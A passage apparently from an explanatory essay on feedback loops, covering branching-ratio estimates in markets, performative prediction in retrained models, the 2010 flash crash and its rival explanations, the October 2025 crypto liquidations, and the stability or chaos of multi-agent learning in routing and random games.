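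Other evidence does not depend on estimating n. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, compared sudden price jumps in 300 US shares with a database of news from 2015 to 2019. Excluding market-wide events left 106,680 clusters of jumps, of which only 1,073 (about 1%) coincided with news about the company. Jumps after news were abrupt, while price movements tended to build up gradually before the other jumps, as expected from feedback. The difference in how the jumps develop is a stronger finding than the 1% figure, which probably understates the role of news because companies make most major announcements outside trading hours and the database can't include everything a trader knows.

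### What the newest estimates change

Two papers from October 2026 raise more basic doubts about the numbers. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined eight heavily traded US shares from November 2016 to December 2017. These shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central feed combines the best prices from all of them. When a share rises by a cent, the feed may receive a new buying price from one exchange a fraction of a millisecond before another exchange withdraws its old selling price. The feed then records two half-cent rises instead of a single one-cent rise, and the model counts the second as a reaction to the first.

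About half of the recorded changes were effects of this sort or similarly brief states. Lee removed them by counting only prices that lasted at least one millisecond, or two milliseconds for Bank of America. The typical branching ratio then ranged from 0.32 for Bank of America to 0.65 for the retailer Target. These values still depend on how freely the model lets the background vary. Lee therefore prefers to report how many events are triggered within one second and within ten seconds, which can be estimated much more reliably from the data. The one-second figure roughly doubled on days when shares reacted to a company's earnings, so outside news and internal feedback can rise together.

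E-mini futures trade on a single exchange, so this fault does not affect the earlier estimates for them. But every estimate of n has a more general problem, because a late reaction and an unrelated event look almost the same in a record of limited length, as *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) explains.

Most methods assume that n stays constant and below 1, which excludes escalation from the start. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) simulated a system whose n rose from 0.65 to 1.35 in a short burst and then fell back. A standard fit typically gave 0.96, which describes neither the calm periods nor the burst. In 86% of the simulated records, the fit could not rule out a system permanently at the critical value. In the same records, 92% of events were triggered, so the rule that n equals the triggered share fails when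 n changes. That share cannot exceed 100%, even when n is above 1.

This matters because escalation is by definition a period with a gain above 1. The flash crash estimate of 0.95 came from a model with constant settings in each window, so it cannot show whether the gain briefly passed 1. Sornette proposed a method that detects such bursts directly and tested it on a 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea. The method correctly showed that each early hospital case had led to several more, and that this had stopped before new cases peaked. The paper does not apply the method to a market crash.

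### Models that change their own training data

Reflexivity also occurs in machine learning. A lender's model that predicts who will repay also affects who gets a loan and on what terms, which changes the data for the next version. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that its previous version has influenced.

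Training chooses the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to minimise a loss, which is a penalty for errors. The result depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε: if the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε units. The distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the old data to turn them into the new.
- Strong convexity, γ: the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and its slope increases by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters. A large γ means a steep bowl with a clearly defined lowest point.
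- Smoothness, β: the slope of the loss changes by at most β when either the data or the parameters change by one unit.

With repeated retraining, the model approaches a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the lowest point of the loss moves by at most βε/γ. This ratio is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain, the share of a change that one round of retraining passes on to the next. When ε is less than γ/β, the ratio is below 1, so the changes shrink by at least that factor every round.

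For example, suppose an online shop forecasts weekly sales of a product and displays the product more prominently when the forecast is higher. Average sales are 40 units plus 0.6 times the forecast. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so ε, which is 0.6 here, is below its limit of 1. If the first forecast is 50, the shop sells 70. The retrained model then forecasts 70, and the shop sells 82. With further retraining, sales rise to 89, then 94, and eventually settle at 100.

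Suppose instead that customers respond more strongly, and sales are 1.2 times the forecast minus 20. A forecast of 100 is still right, but other forecasts no longer move back toward it. A forecast of 110 leads to sales of 112, then 114.4, then 117.3, and sales keep growing until something outside the model, such as the size of the warehouse, stops them.

A stable model can be accurate about a situation that it helped to create, which is the problem Soros described. In the first version of the example, the shop's final forecast of 100 is perfect, but sales would be only 40 if the forecast were zero. The stable model also may not be the best one for the shop. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which performs best once its own influence on the data is included.

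The theorem also has demanding conditions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that the loss must have a minimum curvature as well as being convex, because otherwise a tiny change in the data can move its lowest point a long way. The losses of neural networks are usually not even convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge in such cases, under somewhat different assumptions about how the data respond.

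If a lender's model approves everyone above a certain score, a tiny change in the model can switch some applicants from refusal to approval, and the data may change abruptly. If that happens, no finite ε describes the response, and retraining can become unstable. Even when the response is smooth, the developer can calculate γ and β from the loss but has to measure ε by deploying different models and seeing how people react. That measurement may become inaccurate if other firms' models are changing the same people's behaviour.

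## What happened in the flash crash of 2010?

On 6 May 2010, a program selling stock index futures reacted within a minute to the volume of trading, which its own sales helped to raise. US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash for almost five months. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of their summary. The main academic study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), used records identifying the account on each side of every trade in E-mini futures, the S&P 500 contracts in which the fall began. The regulators' findings and the academic study are not independent, because all four academics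 had worked for the CFTC and the regulators drew on an early version of their analysis.

### From 2:32 to 3:06 p.m.

Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge, so the company would gain on the contracts if the shares it owned lost value. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no price limit or minimum duration, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using a combination of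 manual orders and programs that took price and time into account.

Fast trading firms were among the first buyers, and by 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought E-mini contracts whenever they became slightly cheaper than the shares, and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling to the stock market. From 2:41 to 2:44 the fast trading firms sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.

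Buyers then became so scarce that the fast traders mostly dealt with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

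| Time | E-mini price | Contracts sold by the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | 0 |
| 2:45:28, trading pauses | 1,056.00 | about 35,000 |
| 2:45:33, trading resumes | 1,056.75 | about 35,000 |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | 75,000 (finished at about 2:51) |

At 2:45:28 the next trade would have lowered the price by 6.5 points. The exchange's computers allowed jumps of no more than six points, so they paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. Five seconds after trading resumed, the price began to climb.

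### Did the program feed on its own volume?

The regulators' staff wrote that the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, even though other investors had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) gave this feedback as the main explanation, with the first sales raising volume and the higher volume making the program sell more. Kyle's slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, included the fast traders in the loop, because their hot-potato trading raised volume, which sped up the program and "probably" increased its effect on the price.

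A simple model gives the strength that this loop would have needed. Let V(t) be the total volume in minute t, and B the volume that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

V(t) = B + 0.09m·V(t−1)

The loop gain is 0.09m. If the first buyer resells the contract once and the next buyer keeps it, m is 2 and the gain is 0.18, so volume settles 22% above B. If the contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles 82% above B. The gain would exceed 1 only if each contract changed hands at least 12 times in a minute.

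The hot-potato trading suggests that contracts changed hands many times near the end, but we can't determine m from the available figures. Dividing the total volume by the program's sales doesn't give m, because a program that sells 9% of the volume will always produce a ratio of about 11, whether it caused the other trades or followed them.

The program may also have fallen behind its target of nine percent of trading volume. Fast traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts from 2:41 to 2:44, just over a third of the total, so about 420,000 contracts changed hands in those four minutes. Nine percent of that is about 38,000, more than the program sold during the whole 13-minute fall. The program therefore seems to have reacted less strongly than its rule implied, just when the loop should have been strongest. The burst of hot-potato trading also came only seconds before the pause, so the program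 had little time to respond to it while prices were still falling.

The recovery after the pause is even harder to reconcile with the loop as a full explanation. The program followed its rule and sold faster as volume grew, from about 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall to about 7,000 a minute during the recovery, yet the price rose while it was selling fastest.

A shortage of buyers made the large sales much more dangerous. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in a 2010 draft that longer-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net during the fall, including the program's 35,000, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Over the next 23 minutes, the sellers sold more than 110,000 and the buyers bought as many.

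Trading volume certainly affected the program's speed, and the program's sales must have added something to volume. But nobody has shown that the gain of this loop exceeded 1, although writers often cite the crash as proof that sales and volume drove each other up without limit. Filimonov and Sornette's branching ratio of 0.95 for that day doesn't settle the question, because it covers price changes of every origin.

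### The fast traders kept to their usual pattern

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They labelled 16 of them high-frequency traders because these accounts bought and sold constantly while keeping their holdings small. A larger group, which the study calls market makers, traded in much the same way but far less often.

For each second, the study compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. During the fall, the fast traders' pattern did not differ significantly overall from the previous three days, but the market makers' pattern changed. The regulators also found fewer market makers active during parts of the crash.

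The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. Their combined holdings stayed below 6,000, while longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The two groups could not have absorbed that excess without trading very differently. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of it. The fast traders were not the main source of the selling either, since the 2,000 contracts they shed were about 6% of what the program sold during the fall.

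Their sales may still have made the fall worse. On the three ordinary days, fast traders placed about a third of the orders that sold immediately to a waiting buyer, but they accounted for 55% of such selling in the last 100 contracts before the price fell a step. Kirilenko and colleagues argued in a 2014 draft that taking the last offers to buy at a price only slightly speeds up price changes in a calm market but can worsen a fall when buyers are scarce.

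The study's conclusions became more cautious. In the 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had "exacerbated" it, and in the 2014 draft that they had contributed to it. In the published version, the researchers drew no causal conclusion from comparing holdings and prices, because each affects the other. That seems right. Their records also contain only completed trades, so they cannot show who cancelled offers to buy.

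Fast traders may have contributed to the crash even though they were found to have behaved as usual. Loop gain depends on price impact as well as on the traders' rules, so the same rule can be harmless at 10 a.m. and dangerous at 2:45 p.m. if offers to buy have dwindled in between. In the morning, those offers totaled about 110,000 contracts, and a sale of 2,000 would have used up less than 2% of them. By 2:45:28 p.m., fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, and the same sale would have exhausted them.

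### The buyers who left

As the E-mini began to recover, hundreds of individual shares and funds were still falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and the fall in the futures triggered these pauses. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume. They told regulators they had wondered whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would cancel their trades, and whether they had missed news of a catastrophe. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market completely. Other firms traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

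Falling prices also triggered more selling. Many private investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a set price. Firms that normally filled such orders themselves instead sent most of them to the exchanges, where hardly anyone was buying.

Some orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Some shares sold for as little as a penny, and a few for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

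A fall in price made some firms stop buying and some investors start selling, and both reactions pushed prices down further. The evidence for this loop is stronger than for the one through volume. The regulators confirmed the withdrawals in interviews, though they did not measure how much each one added to the fall.

Each firm's pause was triggered by a different combination of signals, but a large enough fall crossed many firms' limits at about the same time. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. The exchange's five-second pause instead stopped all E-mini trading at once, which gave buyers time to place orders. The price began to rise within seconds, which suggests that the pause helped, though one event can't show what would have happened without it.

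### Rival explanations

The finance professor J. R. Varma complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) that the regulators' report contained many impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, had published its own account four days after the crash. It described the exchange's automatic safeguards and noted that its futures were rising while some shares were still falling. On this view, the automated market corrected itself first and the worst damage happened elsewhere. The size of the fund's order gives this view some support, since 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of that day's E-mini trading. But the order was large compared with the buying available at the time, and by CME's own chronology, the futures fell before the shares. CME also had an interest in defending its market.

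Another explanation is that orders placed by Navinder Sarao, a British trader, contributed to the crash, as American authorities alleged. In 2015 they accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders, with the intention of cancelling them. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them as the price moved, so they looked like heavy selling pressure but rarely led to a sale. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

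farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois, argued that Sarao's influence was far too small to have caused it. On most days his strategy moved the price by about one tick, the smallest possible step, which is a quarter of a point. The E-mini fell by 287 ticks between 2:32 and its low. An average over ordinary days may understate his effect on such a thin market, and other programs may have treated his orders as a warning. However, by the authorities' own account he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His guilty plea establishes that he misled other traders, but it is weak evidence that he caused the crash.

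Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, blame a break in the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect sellers of E-mini contracts with buyers of SPY and individual shares. If they stop, sellers have to rely on whoever is buying E-mini contracts at that moment. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the findings, prices on different markets diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose links broke first also crashed first.

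That order of events supports their explanation, but fast price changes also make arbitrage riskier, so the same turmoil could have caused both the broken links and the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Working links might not have helped much when prices were lowest, since the visible offers to buy SPY were then equivalent to only about 1,200 E-mini contracts, while the fund's program still had 40,000 to sell. Their argument is more persuasive for the minutes before that. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also connects the most extreme price moves to fragmentation, the division of trading in the same security among many exchanges.

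Tight coupling through arbitrage carried the selling from futures into shares within moments, but it also gave the seller access to more buyers. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, cutting the link during a fall could worsen conditions in the market where the selling started.

### Forced sales in crypto markets in October 2025

The cascade in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025 had a clearer external cause. Prices of bitcoin and smaller coins fell sharply after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within about a day, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders held with borrowed money.

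These forced closures, called liquidations, can start the same loss spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen described for hedge funds. But here the exchange's software closes each position automatically, shortly before the trader's own money would run out, without needing a phone call from a lender or a decision by anyone at the exchange.

The exchange's rules therefore set out the reaction to a falling price, whereas in 2010 regulators had to interview firms to learn why they had stopped buying. The size of the feedback is still uncertain, as it is for the quant funds in 2007, because the $19 billion includes positions that the tariff news alone would have pushed to their limits.

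Some exchanges also closed profitable positions, which they do when a losing trader's money and the exchange's reserves can't cover what the winners are owed. This protects the exchange, but a trader who was relying on the winning position to offset losses on other coins loses that offset and may sell them, adding to the fall. Bitcoin regained only part of its loss that day, whereas the E-mini had almost returned to its starting level within 34 minutes. One would expect this difference if the tariff threat had given investors a lasting reason to value bitcoin less.

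## Do systems that learn from one another settle down?

The selling program in the flash crash followed the same rule throughout. Many newer systems change their own rules after each round, based on the results. This learning could calm a feedback loop by leading a system to stop doing whatever made things worse, but whether it does depends on what the other systems are learning at the same time.

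When the carrier's and the shop's defences both adjust their thresholds every night, each new setting suits the other defence as it was before that night's change. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) describes each learning agent's environment as non-stationary for this reason.

Agents that learn together by trial and error routinely show oscillations and abrupt changes in performance during training, according to *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025). The paper proposes a way to tell from the training record whether the agents have settled, are cycling or are behaving chaotically.

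### Two old negative results

Learning would settle if it reached an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed that a sensible learning rule can run forever without reaching one. In a game like his, two players each choose A, B or C. One player, the matcher, wins a point if both choose the same letter. The other, the dodger, wins a point by choosing the letter after the matcher's, with A following C. Under the learning rule, each player picks the letter that would have scored best on average against the other's choices so far.

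If both start at A, the dodger soon moves to B. The matcher eventually follows, the dodger moves on to C, and they keep cycling through the three letters. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each letter a third of the time. They never approach it, because each stay at a letter has to be long enough to outweigh all earlier play, so the stays keep getting longer. The players are no worse off, because somebody wins a point in almost every round, whereas at the equilibrium nobody wins in a third of them.

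Shapley's example concerns one rule in one game, but in 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a broader result about uncoupled rules, in which each player uses its own payoffs and the history of play but not the other players' payoffs. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that no such rule can guarantee reaching equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof covers rules that adjust smoothly and without randomness, and later researchers looked for ways round it by adding randomness and memory. It also doesn't show how often a given rule fails. The result is still relevant to separately owned systems because they are usually uncoupled. For example, the carrier doesn't know what a blocked order costs the shop.

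### Two roads and 1,200 drivers

In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which one would expect learning to succeed. Every day a crowd of drivers chooses between two roads, and each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. At equilibrium, the drivers are split so that both roads take equally long, and this split also gives the shortest average journey. The same model could describe programs that choose between two servers.

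Let x be the share of drivers on the north road and b its share at the equilibrium. After each day, all the drivers shift towards the road that was faster, and the new share is

x' = x/(x + (1 − x)exp(a(x − b)))

If x equals b, the exponential is 1 and nothing changes. If the north road is too busy, the exponential is above 1 and that road's share falls. The number a is the strength of the reaction, and it grows with the number of drivers and their learning rate. Suppose the roads are identical, each car adds half a second to the journey of everyone on its road, and each second of travel time makes a driver reduce the weight on that road by 1%. Then a is about a hundredth of the number of drivers, or about 12 with 1,200 drivers.

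To find out whether traffic settles, we can follow a small error. The rule multiplies the odds, x/(1 − x), by exp(−a(x − b)). Taking logarithms gives

ln(x'/(1 − x')) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b)

Let u be the small distance x − b. Near b, a change of u in the share changes the logarithm by u/(b(1 − b)), so

u'/(b(1 − b)) = u/(b(1 − b)) − au

u' = (1 − ab(1 − b))u

The factor 1 − ab(1 − b) is the slope of the rule at the equilibrium, and its absolute value is the loop gain. When the slope is negative, the error changes sign every day. The error dies out if the slope is between −1 and 1, which requires ab(1 − b) to be below 2. The program that corrected a surplus of servers had the same limit when its figures were current.

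For identical roads, b is 0.5 and the limit is a = 8, or about 800 drivers. With 1,200 drivers, a is 12 and the slope is −2, so a small error doubles and changes sides each day. The table starts with 51% of drivers on the north road.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the north road | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

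From then on, the share swings between about 0.93 and 0.07. Each driver reacts sensibly to the previous day's journey, but they all react at once and overshoot. The swing comes from negative feedback that is too strong, and it can happen without out-of-date figures. Chotibut and colleagues prove that with b = 0.5 traffic always settles if a is 8 or less, and that above 8 almost every starting point leads to a two-day swing.

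### Averages that hide the swing

Over any two days of the swing, each road carries half the traffic on average, as it would at the equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average share is b for every value of a. This follows from the equation for the logarithm, which subtracts a(x − b) from the log odds each day. The share stays within fixed limits (in this example, it ends up between 0.069 and 0.931), so the log odds stay within limits too. The total subtracted is therefore also limited, and the average of x − b must shrink to zero.

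However, the drivers' journeys are much longer than at the equilibrium, where 600 cars use each road and every journey takes 300 seconds. During the swing, 93% of drivers are on the crowded road each day, and the average journey takes 521 seconds. A driver who always took the north road would still average 300 seconds, because it is jammed one day and nearly empty the next. As a grows, almost everyone ends up on the same road each day, and the average journey approaches twice the equilibrium time. An operator who checked only the monthly traffic on each road would conclude that the drivers had found the equilibrium.

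### Unequal roads and chaos

If the roads differ, so that b is not 0.5, the two-day swing can give way to longer cycles and then to chaos as a rises. Chaotic traffic stays within limits but never repeats, and tiny initial differences become large. Chotibut and colleagues prove that traffic becomes chaotic for every unequal split once a is large enough.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, simulate a chaotic case with b = 0.4 and a = 35. If we apply the rule with these values to starting shares of 20% and 20.1% of drivers on the north road, the shares become 22.1% and 21.7% by day 3, 54% and 45% by day 9, and 29% and 97% by day 15. Someone who had measured the initial traffic to within a tenth of a percentage point could not have predicted which road would be busier two weeks later.

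The theorem uses a definition of chaos named after Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. It requires an uncountably infinite set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that keep coming arbitrarily close and moving apart again. A randomly chosen starting point might have zero probability of belonging to this set, so the proof alone doesn't establish that typical traffic is chaotic, and the evidence for that comes from simulations.

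*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to a broad family of learning rules. It also showed that a stable equilibrium and chaos can coexist in the same game. Traffic that starts near the equilibrium settles there, while traffic that starts elsewhere may never settle. An engineer who tested such a system only with small disturbances would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

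### Can a better learning rate prevent it?

For any fixed number of drivers, a low enough learning rate makes the equilibrium stable. But the parameter a also depends on the number of drivers, so the learning rate in the example gives a stable equilibrium with 700 drivers and an unstable one with 900. Choosing the rate that converges fastest leaves little room to add drivers. With identical roads, small errors shrink fastest at a = 4, where the slope is zero, and doubling the number of drivers would bring the system to the limit of stability.

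The margin is smaller when congestion rises more steeply with traffic. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) let the cost of each road rise with the pth power of its traffic. The strength of the reaction then grows with the pth power of the number of drivers. If p is 4, a system tuned to settle as fast as possible reaches its limit with only 19% more drivers. The swing also does more damage, because the average cost can approach 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times when p is 4.

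Traffic can remain chaotic even when drivers adjust their own learning rates. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* for drivers who learn quickly when the two roads have had similar average travel times, and slowly when one has been clearly better. When traffic swings back and forth between the roads, their average travel times become similar, so drivers move towards their fastest learning rate just when they need a slow one.

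Forgetting makes instability begin at smaller values of a, but also makes it more predictable. Bielawski and colleagues let drivers discount the past by a factor σ, which multiplies the old log odds by 1 − σ before each update. For identical roads, the slope becomes 1 − σ − a/4, so the stability limit on a falls from 8 without forgetting to 6 with σ = 0.5. With b = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, traffic at worst swings on a two-day cycle, however large a becomes. With σ = 0.25, chaos still occurs, but only with a much stronger reaction.

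All the drivers in the basic model update on the same day. If only half of them reconsidered their route each day, the correction would be half as strong and the limit for identical roads would double to a = 16. Different learning rates alone do not seem to be enough to prevent chaos. Piliouras and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bielawski and others in which groups of drivers with different, uncoordinated rates still become chaotic.

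### Random games with many players

The drivers' rule is a special case of experience-weighted learning. The economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced this model, which fits people's behaviour in simple games reasonably well. A player keeps a score for each action. After each round, the player multiplies every old score by 1 − α and adds what that action would have earned against the others' strategies. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × score).

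Here α is the rate of forgetting, and β sets how strongly choices follow the scores. If two actions have scores of 3 and 1, a player chooses the higher-scoring one 88% of the time when β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1.

In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied how players learn in typical complicated games. They generated two-player games with random but fixed payoffs and simulated players using experience-weighted learning. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) summarises the findings. Players who forgot quickly and had strongly opposed interests settled on a single stable set of strategies. With longer memories and less strongly opposed interests, they cycled or behaved chaotically. With long memories and shared interests, they settled on any one of many stable sets of strategies.

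Sanders and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of players, p. If the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another, learning settles only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is 2.718. The minimum ratio is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. A hundred players therefore have to forget about ten times as fast as two, relative to how strongly they follow their scores. Competition doesn't remove the effect of numbers. If two players' payoffs always add up to zero, any forgetting at all is enough for them to settle, but this is no longer true with three. For players with opposed interests, the range of settings at which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as their number grows.

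Forgetting helps here, though it lowered the limit for the two roads. The effects differ because Sanders and colleagues assume very small learning steps, so their players do not overshoot. The players fail to settle because they chase one another, like Shapley's matcher and dodger. Forgetting weakens the chase by pulling each player back towards choosing all actions equally often.

The formula is exact only for games with very many actions, and large simulations are impractical because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion random payoffs. The five-player simulations therefore allowed each player only four actions, and in these small games learning settled over a wider range than the formula predicted.

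The assumption of random payoffs is a more serious limitation. The payoffs from any two combinations of actions are unrelated, so raising a price from $4.00 to $4.01 could turn a large profit into a large loss. Real games usually have more structure, which could make them easier or harder to learn. In the model, every player also affects every other player directly, which is roughly true of traders in a single share but not of most computer networks.

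### Fewer neighbours and more exploration

A group can grow without becoming less stable if each member interacts with only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves this for Q-learning, a method closely related to experience-weighted learning. Each agent has an exploration rate T. At a high T it chooses almost at random, and at a low T it nearly always chooses the action with the best record.

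Let δ be the most that one neighbour can change an agent's reward for an action by switching to another action. Learning is certain to settle at a single point if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ × (number of neighbours)

If 1,000 agents form a ring and each interacts with two others, T must exceed 2δ, and adding a million more agents to the ring would not change this. If all 1,000 interact with one another, T must exceed 999δ.

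In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) reached a similar conclusion for random games, which makes the paper a direct reply to Sanders and colleagues. They gave every agent the same number of neighbours and found that stability depended on that number, not on the total number of agents. Their theory is also exact only for very large numbers of actions, but their simulations of smaller games agreed with it.

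Agents that explore enough to settle down often choose actions they have reason to think are worse. Suppose an agent has two actions and one is better by δ. In the ring, at T = 2δ, it chooses the better one only 62% of the time, and in the fully connected group, at T = 999δ, it does so 50.03% of the time. The agents settle at an approximate equilibrium, and the more they explore, the rougher the approximation can be.

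The condition guarantees stability, but less exploration may be enough. If each pair of neighbours plays a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, any positive amount of exploration is enough. Hussain and colleagues also propose a procedure that adjusts exploration rates to bring the agents closer to an exact equilibrium while keeping them stable, but one authority has to set the rates for everyone. A company could set them for its own agents, whereas the carrier and the shop would have to agree on them.

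### Many forecasters of the same outcome

A single model that retrains on data it has influenced settles if its influence is weak enough. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) examines what happens when many models forecast the same outcome and all influence it. One example is hedge funds that forecast prices and move them by trading.

Suppose that 20 navigation apps forecast how many cars will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecasts are high. Without forecasts, 500 cars would come. Each car added to one app's forecast reduces traffic on the bridge by 0.2 cars. If all the apps forecast 100 cars, traffic falls by 400 cars to 100, so the forecasts are right.

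After each day, every app moves its forecast halfway towards the actual number. If all of them forecast 101, only 96 cars come, and the next forecast is 98.5. Then 106 cars come, and the forecast rises to 102.25. The error changes sides each day and grows by half. For n apps, each round multiplies the error by

1 − 0.5(1 + 0.2n)

This is −0.5 with 10 apps, so the error dies out. With 20 apps it is −1.5, so the error grows. Each app's influence and learning rate are the same in both cases. The error dies out only if there are fewer than 15 apps.

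Piliouras and Yu study a richer version, in which each model assigns weights to several pieces of information, and models can differ in influence. If the learning rates are low enough for the models' influence, the models settle at a unique point that also minimises their total error. But Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed learning rates, some settings become chaotic once the models' total influence is large enough. A new forecaster can therefore destabilise a market even if it works exactly like the existing ones. The proof assumes one particular learning method and an outcome that responds linearly to the models, so it doesn't show that any real market has passed this threshold.

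### Barriers in the shape of the equilibria

In the examples so far, slower learning or more exploration would help. Soleymani and colleagues describe an obstacle that comes from the shape of the set of local equilibria. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain to first order from a small change of strategy.

In a simple case, the possible states are like a rubber disc with the equilibria around its rim. A learning rule moves the points of the disc. A rule that left every point on the rim in place and moved all the others to the rim would have to tear the disc, which a continuous rule cannot do. The general proof covers sets of equilibria that contain a loop or a higher-dimensional hole.

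Soleymani and colleagues construct a game with such a loop. Two players each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the payoff formula contains nothing more complicated than squares and products. The equilibria form a closed loop of six edges, plus one separate point. Neither small changes to the payoffs nor more computing power removes the obstacle.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness or make sudden jumps, or rules that always settle, but only at some of the equilibria. The last exception matters most in practice, since reaching any one equilibrium is usually enough. The theorem gives a stronger reason not to promise universal convergence than to expect real systems to fail to settle.

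Piliouras and colleagues show that standard measures of learning can miss instability. They build a game with six agents, each with two actions, in which play is chaotic even though regret shrinks as fast as theory allows. Regret is the amount an agent could have gained by systematically changing its past choices. The chaos occurs only if the agents start in exactly matched pairs. If the pairs are slightly mismatched, the agents fall into one of several cycles, depending on the mismatch.

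### When does cycling become escalation?

Cycling and chaos differ from escalation because they stay within limits. The drivers' swing grew from one percentage point to 43 in about a week. That growth was an escalation, with an initial gain of 2, but it ended because a road cannot carry more than all the traffic. The swing then repeated at the same size. In the chaotic case, the size of the swing varies from day to day, but the road's share of traffic still stays within fixed limits.

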